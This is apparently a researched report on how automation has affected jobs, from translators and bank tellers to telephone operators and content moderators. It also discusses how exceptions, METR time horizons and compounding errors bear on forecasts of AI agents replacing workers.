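*Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025) summarises the best-known estimate of how machine translation affected employment, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey. They compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010, using Google searches to measure interest in Google Translate in each area as a proxy for its use. If the app replaced translators, translator jobs should have grown more slowly where people used it more.

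*AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of research notes from Coconote, reports that each 1% increase in the use of machine translation reduced growth in translator and interpreter employment by about 0.7 percentage points. Frey's essay *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills* puts the total effect at about 28,000 fewer new jobs than expected between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 2,200 a year. Because these were mostly jobs that were never created, few people would have noticed the loss. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023) describes an OECD study of job advertisements, which found that vacancies for language professionals were stable from 2015 to 2019. Both findings can be right if vacancies would otherwise have grown.

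Llanos-Paredes and Frey also looked at job advertisements in any occupation that ask for a foreign language. Demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German weakened in areas that used machine translation more, though less so in IT and engineering. Machine translation could therefore erode the advantage of speaking a second language for workers who aren't translators, such as receptionists.

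Heavy use of Google Translate and weak growth in translator jobs might have a common cause, such as a local decline in trade or immigration. Other factors could hide some of the job losses. For example, a city that attracts many immigrants probably has more people searching for Google Translate and also hires more interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to correct for such biases with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much an area uses the app but should have no other link to translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both support their result, but no test can fully prove that an instrument has no other link to jobs.

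The translation-technology vendor wxrks objects that individuals search for Google Translate, while the companies that buy most translation use long-term contracts. The criticism is fair, because searches probably track everyday uses, such as a clinic or small shop that no longer calls an interpreter, better than the translation of a carmaker's manuals. The vendor also objects that agencies don't advertise jobs, but this matters less because the employment estimate uses a national household survey.

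A bigger problem is that translators can easily work for clients in other areas. If a client in New York switches to software, that may eliminate a translator's job in Ohio, which would make the measured differences between areas too small. On the other hand, if some work moved from one area to another, adding up the local losses would exaggerate the national one. The figure of 28,000 is best treated as a rough estimate. It also combines translators with interpreters, and most of the period it covers came before ChatGPT.

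Studies of freelance platforms use a different comparison and reach a similar conclusion. In 2016 and 2017, Google switched to more accurate translation software based on neural networks, one group of languages at a time. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* used the switch as a natural experiment and found that people bought fewer human translations afterwards. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the fall at 13% to 20% for routine texts. *AI and Jobs* (2023), which could cover only the first few months after ChatGPT came out, found that translators on one platform accepted 9% fewer jobs than comparable freelancers in construction design.

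### Employment and pay since language models

The Financial Times reports that the number of American translators and interpreters grew steeply until about 2010, then barely grew, and has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, but if total employment has grown, their number has fallen by less than that. Their typical pay is below the average for the whole economy for the first time.

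Those figures exclude freelancers, who have probably lost more. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

Accounts differ on what happened to pay before that. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) says translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared, then recovered as they moved to harder work. The Financial Times found that their pay relative to other workers peaked around 2010 and has fallen since. Both could be true if translators' pay recovered in dollars but grew more slowly than other workers' pay.

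China's figures fit the fourth view more closely. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”* (樊, 2026) reports on a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Citing an industry report, Peng said that about 6.87 million people in China worked in translation, 0.9% more than a year earlier, while the industry's output fell in 2025. More people were therefore sharing less revenue. Peng cautions that the output figure leaves out technology companies that now sell AI translation, so some of the missing revenue went to them. Nearly 30% of translation tasks in China no longer involve a person, and about 40% go to post-editors.

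In the survey that Slator reports, 43% of freelancers and agencies had received fewer requests, while 74% of corporate respondents and 76% of public-sector teams said demand inside their own organisations was steady or growing. Slator concludes that work is moving and demand has not shrunk. Outside translators can hardly tell a move from a fall in demand, because they lose orders when companies translate texts in-house with software.

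For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all 2,750 or so members of Quebec's professional association for translators to take a survey in late 2025, and 175 completed it. Most respondents agreed that their work was shifting from translating towards post-editing, and many reported losing work because of AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it and 17.8% were undecided. But when asked how they felt about AI in their profession, 44% had mixed feelings and over a quarter were positive.

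The percentages are rough because so few people responded. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey would have missed most of those who had already quit. Nearly half of respondents had worked for more than 20 years, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners. Software also translates relatively well between English and French, and the federal government's Translation Bureau, the main employer of Canadian translators, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

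Post-editing is still a minority of the work in some countries. Bowker and Rodrigues cite a British survey in which it averaged 23.5% of translators' work, although nearly a fifth of respondents spent more than half their time on it. Respondents who did more post-editing thought their pay was less fair. In a French survey from 2022, 57% refused to do it because it was dull or badly paid. Experienced translators told the Financial Times the same, and as they leave, less experienced people take the work.

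### Did the machine take the expert part?

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which tasks it removes. In their model, workers must be able to do every task that remains in their occupation. Removing the easy tasks raises pay and reduces employment, as Gans described for accounting clerks. Removing the expert tasks opens the job to more people, which lowers pay and raises employment.

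To test this, they measured how specialised the words in official task descriptions were, on the assumption that rare words tied to one field signal expertise. They then compared the tasks listed for 303 US occupations in 1977 with those in 2018. The pattern held across the data, and two kinds of clerk show it clearly (pay is per hour, adjusted for inflation):

| | What computers mostly took over | Change in pay | Change in employment |
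|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, 1980 to 2018 | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | $13.07 to $18.17 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks, 1980 to 2018 | Expert tasks, such as checking prices against official minimums | $14.30 to $12.43 | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| US translators and interpreters | Disputed | Now below the national average | Share of jobs almost 20% below its peak |

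The Financial Times groups translators with inventory clerks because software took over the creative problem of conveying meaning in another language and left them routine work. For experienced software developers, by contrast, AI took over typing out code and left them the design. When a job loses its expert tasks, pay is predicted to fall, less experienced workers to enter, and employment to rise. Translators' pay did fall and less experienced post-editors did arrive, but employment fell as well.

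It isn't clear that post-editing needs less expertise, either. Finding a mistake in a fluent translation takes someone who could have translated the sentence correctly, and Rawson thinks it takes more effort. If the job had come to require more expertise, employment should have fallen, as it did, but pay should have risen.

A better explanation is that buyers want less human translation at any given price. Autor and Thompson found that the number of tasks in an occupation matters separately from their difficulty, and that occupations that lose tasks tend to shrink. Their predictions about expertise assume that demand for an occupation's output is elastic. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen simply because the clerks' productivity grew faster than demand. The same seems to have happened in translation. Frey notes that US translation industry revenue grew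 from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, which is less than inflation. People surely translated far more text in 2021 than in 2012, but most of the extra text went through free software.

The model also depends on the remaining tasks still needing someone from the occupation, which is no longer true when a client drops the post-editor and accepts the raw draft. The fourth view is therefore right about pay and working conditions in much of translation, but some of these jobs are already moving past the stage it describes.

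### Work where translators keep their standing

Translation is many small markets, and some have held up much better than others. Understanding AI reports that people still do most legal and medical translation. Mistakes in both fields can have serious consequences, and clients who care about quality pay more for someone who knows the subject. A translator may need to know things that are not in the text, such as what a mountain-bike part looks like.

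Liability, which belongs to the third view, probably protects legal translators more than the difficulty of the language does. One user quoted in *Beyond Accuracy* finds that German-to-English software works wonderfully on legal language and badly on casual or creative texts. But the protection is patchy, since the translator whose agencies halved their rates worked partly on legal texts.

Software handles creative texts worse, but that has not helped television subtitlers, because broadcasters and streaming services can tolerate clumsy subtitles. Book publishers are stricter. Peng said that no reputable Chinese publisher would print an unedited machine translation, though this does not rule out post-editing. Mao and Zheng interviewed 41 translators and surveyed 268 who used generative AI. They report that AI still struggles with literary expression and with languages for which there is little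 training data, and that relying on it too heavily, especially for work that needs expertise, weakened translators' sense of professional identity.

虎嗅网 describes Anna, a company founder in China's conference interpreting business, whose revenue halved in 2020 when the pandemic stopped international meetings. She concentrated on medicine, and revenue is back to between 600,000 and 700,000 yuan a year, close to its earlier level. She charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with a day rate of 3,500 in 2017. She credits confidentiality, specialist knowledge and quick reactions in live discussion. Smaller events increasingly use AI subtitles, and interpreters have lost at least a fifth of their orders to them.

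Newcomers have trouble entering these protected markets. Software now does most of the simple, cheap jobs on which Anna's generation learned, and clients with difficult work want translators with years of experience. Of the 48 Quebec respondents who could supervise a student placement, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI, and another ten were less willing. Bainbridge foresaw the same training problem in industrial plants. A shortage of experienced translators might eventually raise the pay of those who remain, unless software can do their work by then.

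Interpreters can keep their jobs while their working conditions get worse. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, spoke to employees of LanguageLine Solutions, which supplies interpreters by phone and video. They still have work, but they report heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. They have some of the same protection as Anna, because live conversation is hard to automate and mistakes in a hospital can be dangerous. But they have less bargaining power, because LanguageLine sets their schedules, while Anna negotiates with clients directly.

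## Jobs that shrank although exceptions remained

Some translation clients now use machine drafts without paying anyone to correct them, although the drafts still contain mistakes. Other occupations shrank in a similar way long before language models existed, and they are the best evidence against the view that exceptions keep people in work.

A job counts as a counterexample if machines took over its ordinary cases and headcount fell sharply, say by a third or more, even though exceptions kept arising. A job whose exceptions disappeared doesn't count, because its decline would support Amodei's argument that the remaining work runs out. A job that was only renamed doesn't count either. Even a counterexample refutes only the claim that exceptions protect most of the people in a job, since a few specialists may well remain.

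### Bank tellers and cash machines

For many years economists used bank tellers to show that automation need not destroy jobs. Bessen (2015) reported in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban bank branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, because cash machines had taken over much of the routine work. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other products to customers they knew.

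*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gave general reasons why automation had not wiped out most jobs. In a short essay for TED, Autor took bank tellers as his example and used the O-ring principle to explain why their remaining tasks became more valuable.

By Bessen's figures, the new branches made up for most of the lost work. With 13 tellers per branch and 43% more branches, banks would need 18.6 tellers for every 20 they had before, or 7% fewer. Keeping the same number of tellers would have required 54% more branches. Growth elsewhere presumably covered the difference, since total teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*.

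Cash machines may also explain fewer of the new branches than Bessen argues. *The demise of branch banking* (Keil and Ongena, 2024) cites several studies that attribute the branch boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s to deregulation, which made it easier for banks to expand within and between states. If those studies are right, deregulation, rather than elastic demand, saved many of the tellers' jobs.

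### Bank tellers and the phone

In his blog post *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) argues that replacing workers takes much more than automating their tasks. Cash machines took over some of a branch's work, but the branch still needed people for the rest. Mobile banking removed the reason for most visits. The tasks that only a teller could do were as hard to automate as ever, but far fewer customers came in to ask for them. Schickling reports that 36% of bank customers called branches their main way of banking in 2007, and 9% did in 2025.

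The fall in employment that Oks describes, from 332,000 tellers in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022, comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, which leaves out part-time tellers. The Bureau's counts of all tellers come from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, the May 2011 edition and its current job profile, *Tellers*:

| Year | Full-time tellers | All tellers |
|---|---|---|
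| 2007 | 342,000 | 607,960 |
| 2010 | 332,000 | – |
| 2011 | 283,000 | 544,150 |
| 2022 | 164,000 | – |
| 2025 | 183,000 | 339,200 |
| Change, 2007 to 2025 | −46% | −44% |

Oks measures from near the peak almost to the lowest point, so the fall looks slightly steeper than it has been over the longer period. But the two series agree closely, and both show a decline of well over a third. About a quarter of the total loss had happened by May 2011, when few customers banked by phone, so the financial crisis is a more likely cause of that part.

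Branch closures explain less than half of the later decline in tellers. *Where's The Bank?* (Adams and Sherlund, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that the number of branches fell by 19% between 2014 and 2024. The number of full-time tellers fell by 39% over the same years, which implies about a quarter fewer per branch.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the phone caused. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, put most weight on how much a bank earns from deposits. Customers who move their money to get better interest rates make a branch less profitable. Banks recently closed about 5% of branches a year in the areas with the most customers of this kind, compared with less than 2% in the areas with the fewest. These customers are also quick to adopt mobile banking, so this explanation largely adds a step to Oks's.

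Keil and Ongena's results are harder to reconcile with his. A branch was 21% more likely to close if its bank had recently merged, and 215% more likely if the merging banks' networks overlapped. Closures were more strongly associated with technology that banks used internally than with online services for customers. They warn that their data cannot establish causes, and that closures may have led banks to adopt technology rather than the reverse.

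In the most direct test of the phone's effect, *Bank Competition amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) found that full 3G mobile coverage reduced a county's bank branches by only 1.3%. Phone companies might build first in places that were changing anyway, so the study used the frequency of lightning, which makes networks more expensive to build and maintain, to predict where 3G arrived late. However, a comparison between counties would miss much of what a bank does nationwide, such as launching an app for all its customers and cutting staff everywhere.

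The law also had to change before customers could bank from home. Schickling points to a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same legal standing as handwritten ones. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) mentions the Check 21 Act of 2003, which made it possible to deposit a cheque by photographing it.

Some of the missing tellers still work in branches under another title. American Banker's *Why Regions did away with teller jobs* describes how Regions Financial, a bank in Alabama, merged its tellers into one group of "bankers" who handle both transactions and sales, without necessarily dismissing anyone. ABA Banking Journal cites a study in which such combined roles grew from 6% to 22% of branch staff in three years from early 2013. The number of full-time tellers fell by 11% between 2013 and 2016, so new titles could account for the whole fall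 in those years. They are a less convincing explanation for the 32% fall between 2019 and 2022, when banks closed more than 4,000 branches in a single year.

Tellers therefore probably qualify as a counterexample, although the official figures overstate the fall in the number of people doing a teller's work. Exceptions certainly persisted, as head tellers still sort out errors in customers' accounts and some customers still bring in problems that no app covers. The Bureau expects another 13% of teller jobs to disappear by 2035, partly because better machines will leave tellers "only the most complex customer service tasks". If exceptions keep people in work, that specialisation should protect tellers, but the Bureau gives it as a reason for lower demand.

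Banks dealt with the remaining exceptions mostly by pooling them, so that each teller serves a wider area. The average distance to the nearest branch rose by no more than 0.28 miles, so most people with an unusual problem can still find a teller. Video kiosks take pooling further, because a teller on a screen can serve customers at many machines. According to Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, these kiosks can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which limits where they make sense.

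Branch closures harmed some customers. Jiang and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that 11% of customers who depended on branches would leave the banking system as branches closed, before counting any benefit from new competitors. In a later version of the study, Jiang, Yu and Zhang found that the share of people without a bank account fell among the young and rose among the elderly.

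### Telephone operators and lift operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The rotary dial let callers make connections themselves, and by 1940 AT&T had installed mechanical switching in exchanges serving more than half of the US network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. When a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

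Callers still dialled wrong numbers, needed numbers they did not know or wanted connections they could not dial themselves. A smaller group of operators handled many of these calls, though callers mostly dealt with wrong numbers themselves by hanging up and trying again. Bessen notes that when companies later automated their own switchboards, receptionists took over the part of the operators' job that involved talking to people.

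Young women entering the labour market after the switch found other work, notably as secretaries and in food service, so their employment rate did not fall. But ten years later, women who were already operators at the time of the switch were less likely to have a job than similar women in cities that had not switched, and if they were working, they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

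Mechanical switching replaced operators abruptly in each city but very slowly across AT&T. Inventors had developed the technology in the 1880s, and the company took most of a century to finish installing it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the way the rest of the business depended on operators, who once made up more than half of its workforce. AT&T had to reorganise itself and adapt the equipment before the machines were useful. The tasks around the automated step protected operators' jobs for decades, as the O-ring argument would predict, but that protection ended within months in each city.

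Lift operators disappeared more completely. Economists often cite the job as the only one of roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation has eliminated. Operators opened the doors, stopped the car level with the floor and directed visitors. Automatic controls took over the first two tasks, and passengers learned to press a button and read the sign in the lobby.

Lifts still get stuck, but a trapped passenger can press an alarm to reach a monitoring centre, and a mechanic or the fire service then frees them. One centre can cover thousands of lifts because calls are rare and a stuck lift is usually safe to wait in. Bainbridge allowed for automation without an operator where a system can shut itself down simply and cheaply, as a lift can. But if only one occupation in 270 vanished this way, few jobs can have had exceptions so easily handled by people based elsewhere.

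### Content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts on a social platform break its rules. Software scores each post, removes those it is confident break the rules, leaves most of the others up and sends uncertain ones to a person. The platform sets the score thresholds, so it controls how many exceptions there are. It can eliminate most of them by letting the software handle them and accepting the resulting mistakes.

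YouTube relied more on software to remove videos in spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. From April to June it removed 11.4 million videos, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. Creators appealed about 325,000 of the removals, and YouTube restored roughly half of those videos, up from 25% before. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, so nobody knows how many other videos the software removed wrongly. The mistakes harmed creators much more than YouTube, but YouTube still brought back more human reviewers that September.

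Platforms have since relied more on software. In August 2025, TikTok put several hundred moderation jobs in Britain at risk and said that automated systems took down more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure excludes posts that moderators reviewed and left up, and it doesn't measure the hours spent on the other removals. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would act on less serious violations only after a user reported them, accepting that more bad posts would stay up and relying on users to find them.

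Moderation is a plausible but unproven counterexample. US employment statistics have no separate category for moderators, and many of them work for contractors in other countries. TikTok said that some of the British work would move to other European offices and to outside firms, so the cuts there overstate the number of jobs lost. European Union law limits how far platforms can automate moderation, because users can challenge a removal and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. Like radiologists' signatures, these human decisions are required however accurate the software becomes.

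### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, so doctors advise people with diabetes to have regular eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the result. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

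The system excludes exceptions instead of handling them. If a photograph is too poor, it prompts for another, and if that fails it gives no result. It is not for patients who have already been diagnosed with serious eye disease or who have symptoms such as blurred vision, and the FDA advised against using it in pregnancy, when the disease can progress quickly.

In the trial behind the authorisation, 96% of patients could get a result. The system caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 100 of them with more than mild disease, roughly 200 would go to a specialist. These would be about 84 correct referrals, 78 false alarms and 40 patients without a result. The software would wrongly clear about a dozen people.

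If all 1,000 people would otherwise have seen a specialist, the software removes four-fifths of those visits. But many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, so screening them at an ordinary clinic can bring specialists patients they would never have seen. Specialists also spend much of their time on treatment. Eye screening is therefore not an example of a job that shrank. The jobs most at risk are those of the trained graders who read such photographs in national screening programmes like England's.

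### Ways round exceptions in the four industries

These cases contain five ways of getting round exceptions, and they do not affect paid work equally. A clinic that refuses an unsuitable patient sends that patient to another professional, so the human work survives somewhere else. A phone company that gets callers to redial their own wrong numbers removes the work from the payroll altogether. The table shows where each approach looks feasible:

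| Way round exceptions | Earlier example | Where it is most open | Where it is hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the service | Mobile banking | Call centres, trucking | Radiology |
| Refuse unusual cases | Eye screening | Trucking | Call centres |
| Pass them to the customer | Dial telephones | Translation, call centres | Radiology |
| Pool them among a few specialists | Lift alarms, video tellers | Trucking, call centres | Translation |
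| Accept more errors | Content moderation | Translation | Trucking, radiology |

Call centres come closest to the tellers' situation. A company that stops sending confusing bills gets fewer calls about them, and one that lets customers correct an address or cancel an order in an app no longer needs staff to do it. Both changes reduce calls without improving the AI agent. Refusing to handle unusual cases is harder, because a customer whose money has gone missing will not accept that the case is too unusual, and a bank generally has a legal duty to investigate. Companies can pay small claims without question, but that invites fraud.

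Translators are the most vulnerable to people simply accepting errors. A company can publish a slightly clumsy product description at little risk, and a reader can run a foreign website through a free program and put up with the result. Errors are harder to accept in legal, medical and literary texts. Pooling saves agencies little, because a post-editor usually still has to check the whole text.

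Trucking firms can't accept more crashes, but they can choose their routes. Highway terminals are one such redesign, because they keep driverless trucks off city streets. Firms can also keep these trucks off the road in snow. Both decisions leave work for human drivers. Pooling remote specialists would save far more labour if Aurora reached its target of ten trucks per specialist.

Radiology has the fewest ways to reduce the human work that exceptions require. Patients cannot read their own scans, and a hospital that accepted more missed cancers would face lawsuits. If software refuses a blurry image, a technician has to repeat the scan or a radiologist has to read it. Hospitals can pool difficult scans among remote specialists, but American payment rules still call for a physician's reading. A new test, perhaps a blood test, could make some scans unnecessary, much as mobile banking replaced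 some branch visits. It would reduce radiologists' work even if software never learned to read those scans.

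## What exceptions imply for forecasts of AI agents replacing jobs

Forecasts of job losses usually start from a measure of what software can do, such as the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or the length of task that an AI agent can finish. Neither measure shows how many cases would still reach a person or how long those cases would take, so forecasters make assumptions about both.

### Exposure scores

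An exposure score measures how many of a job's tasks a technology could do or speed up. The best-known early example comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Osborne and Frey. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand, counting an occupation as automatable only if computers could do all of its tasks. A statistical model then extended those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. Occupations with a chance of automation above 70% accounted for 47% of American jobs.

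Many people took the 47% as a forecast of job losses, although Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. Their scores also poorly predicted which occupations would be hurt first. Heavy truck drivers scored 79% and translators and interpreters 38%, but software has reduced translators' work and pay while hardly affecting truckers so far. Bank tellers, at 98%, did lose many jobs, though largely because customers stopped visiting branches.

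Researchers have more recently scored individual tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports the earlier paper's finding that, allowing for likely future software, more than 46% of workers could speed up over half of their tasks. Tawil treats such figures as an upper bound on automation.

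Scoring whole tasks hides the exceptions within them. The tasks usually come from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) counts 18,796 task requirements for 923 occupations in it. That is about 20 per occupation, while the refund shop has 60 kinds of request in its long tail alone. An entry such as "process refunds" would get one score covering both the unworn coat and the single returned shoe.

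Adding up exposed tasks therefore does not give headcount. Suppose a refund clerk's job has ten listed tasks and AI can do eight of them, an exposure of 80%. Even without counting checks, the shop needs three more numbers to work out its staffing:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the two tasks AI cannot do | 40% | 10% |
| Exceptions, as a share of hours on the other eight tasks | 30% | 10% |
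| Growth in requests | 50% | 0% |
| Staff needed, compared with before | 87% | 19% |

In Shop A, people keep the 40% and another 18% in exceptions (0.3 × 60%), and the growth in requests raises the total from 58% to 87%. Shop A therefore loses about an eighth of its staff, while the other shop loses four-fifths despite having the same exposure score. Gans and Goldfarb also point out that exposure scores exaggerate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

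Exposure scores are more useful for comparing groups of workers. Tawil cites research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to other workers after ChatGPT's release. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

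1. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, mainly in software, and records their times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an even chance.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the update estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

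A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though the model itself usually needs much less time. That success rate is an average, and results can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

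The value of a 50% success rate depends on how easily a firm can spot the failures. Suppose each task would take an employee 27 hours. If an automatic test finds the failures and the employee redoes them, the firm saves half the hours. If the employee has to spend six hours checking every result, the average task takes 19.5 hours (6 + 0.5 × 27), and the firm saves 28%. Once a check takes more than 13.5 hours, the agent adds work. Software can check the results of METR's tasks, but it can't check much office work.

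Few firms would accept a 50% success rate without checks, so the length of task that an agent completes more reliably matters more. Margondai and colleagues report that METR's earlier data fit a model in which the agent runs a constant risk of failure as a task gets longer:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length / 50% horizon)

With a 27-hour horizon, the formula gives 8.7 hours at 80% reliability, 4.1 hours at 90% and 23 minutes at 99%. METR does not measure the 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, including very short ones, but it expects the trend to be similar. If it is, and if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would grow from 23 minutes to a full working day in about 16 months, which is a strong reason to expect the remaining work to run out quickly.

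The doubling time is the firmer part of that argument. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

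METR's time horizon also may not apply to ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. The tests don't measure the advantage of, for example, a finance employee who knows which supplier always sends faulty invoices. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), did not rule out a slower trend on the tasks needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

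OpenAI has published success rates for tasks its researchers give to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

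*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's. Those estimates put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would make agents look worse than they are.

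OpenAI's figures also suggest that the kind of task affects agents' success more than its length does. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a 46% success rate at around three hours would mean about 21% at six hours (0.46 × 0.46) and about 95% at 12 minutes. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks and, by Naam's estimate, only 80% of the 12-minute ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks.

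The refund requests that the agent cannot solve take a clerk 24 minutes, far less than 27 hours. They are hard because the policy doesn't cover them or what the customer says contradicts the record, so an agent that can handle longer tasks may still fail at them.

### Errors that compound

An agent that replaces a whole job has to complete many steps in a row. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake at any step ruins the result, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ:

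| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If an AI agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time, 642 of every 1,000 cases in a 20-step workflow either go to a person or are delivered wrong. At 99.9%, only 20 do. This gain of about five percentage points per step removes 97% of the exceptions, so a workflow that looks impossible to automate can become mostly automatic after a modest improvement in accuracy.

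The formula assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. If it caught and repaired nine out of ten, its effective success rate at each step would rise from 95% to 99.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps would rise from 36% to 90%. Agents that check their own work can therefore do much better than their first attempts suggest. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' test often failed to check their work when an operation returned an unclear status.

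The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but repeated trials show they are not. On Sierra's banking test, the best model passed 37.4% of tasks on one try and 20.6% on all four tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been only about 2% (0.374⁴). The model must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, looked at the 19 software tasks in METR's older set that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released early in 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this was much too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original prediction,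 but it comes from a harder set of tasks.

Failures that cluster are easier for a firm to manage than random ones. If the agent always fails on partial returns paid with a gift card, the shop can send those requests straight to a clerk and check the rest less closely. Someone has to check every request if the failures are a random 5%. Clustered failures therefore require fewer checks but leave clerks with a more stable set of exceptions to handle.

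Clustered errors also make a second AI model less useful as a checker. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports a test on company-policy work with five runs per task. When two models from different companies failed the same task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against 30% expected by chance. Toloka attributes this to shared blind spots in how models read company policies. Two models that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but could miss close to 10% if they missed mostly the same errors.

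A firm pays for consistent results, so a forecast also has to count the cases that an agent gets right only sometimes. Suppose an agent handles 95% of requests correctly on a single try, but only 85% correctly on every try. A forecaster who counted only 5% of requests as exceptions would miss two-thirds of the 15% that the firm cannot safely trust to the agent.

### Tests on paid work

Tests on realistic work show how much the share of exceptions depends on the kind of work. Signal65, a commercial test laboratory, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 agent jobs, with no partial credit. At that rate, exceptions would be 1.4% of cases. The model also invented answers to 0.7% of the questions whose answers were not in its documents, compared with 7.6% for Claude Opus 5. An agent that invents fewer answers makes fewer errors that surface late.

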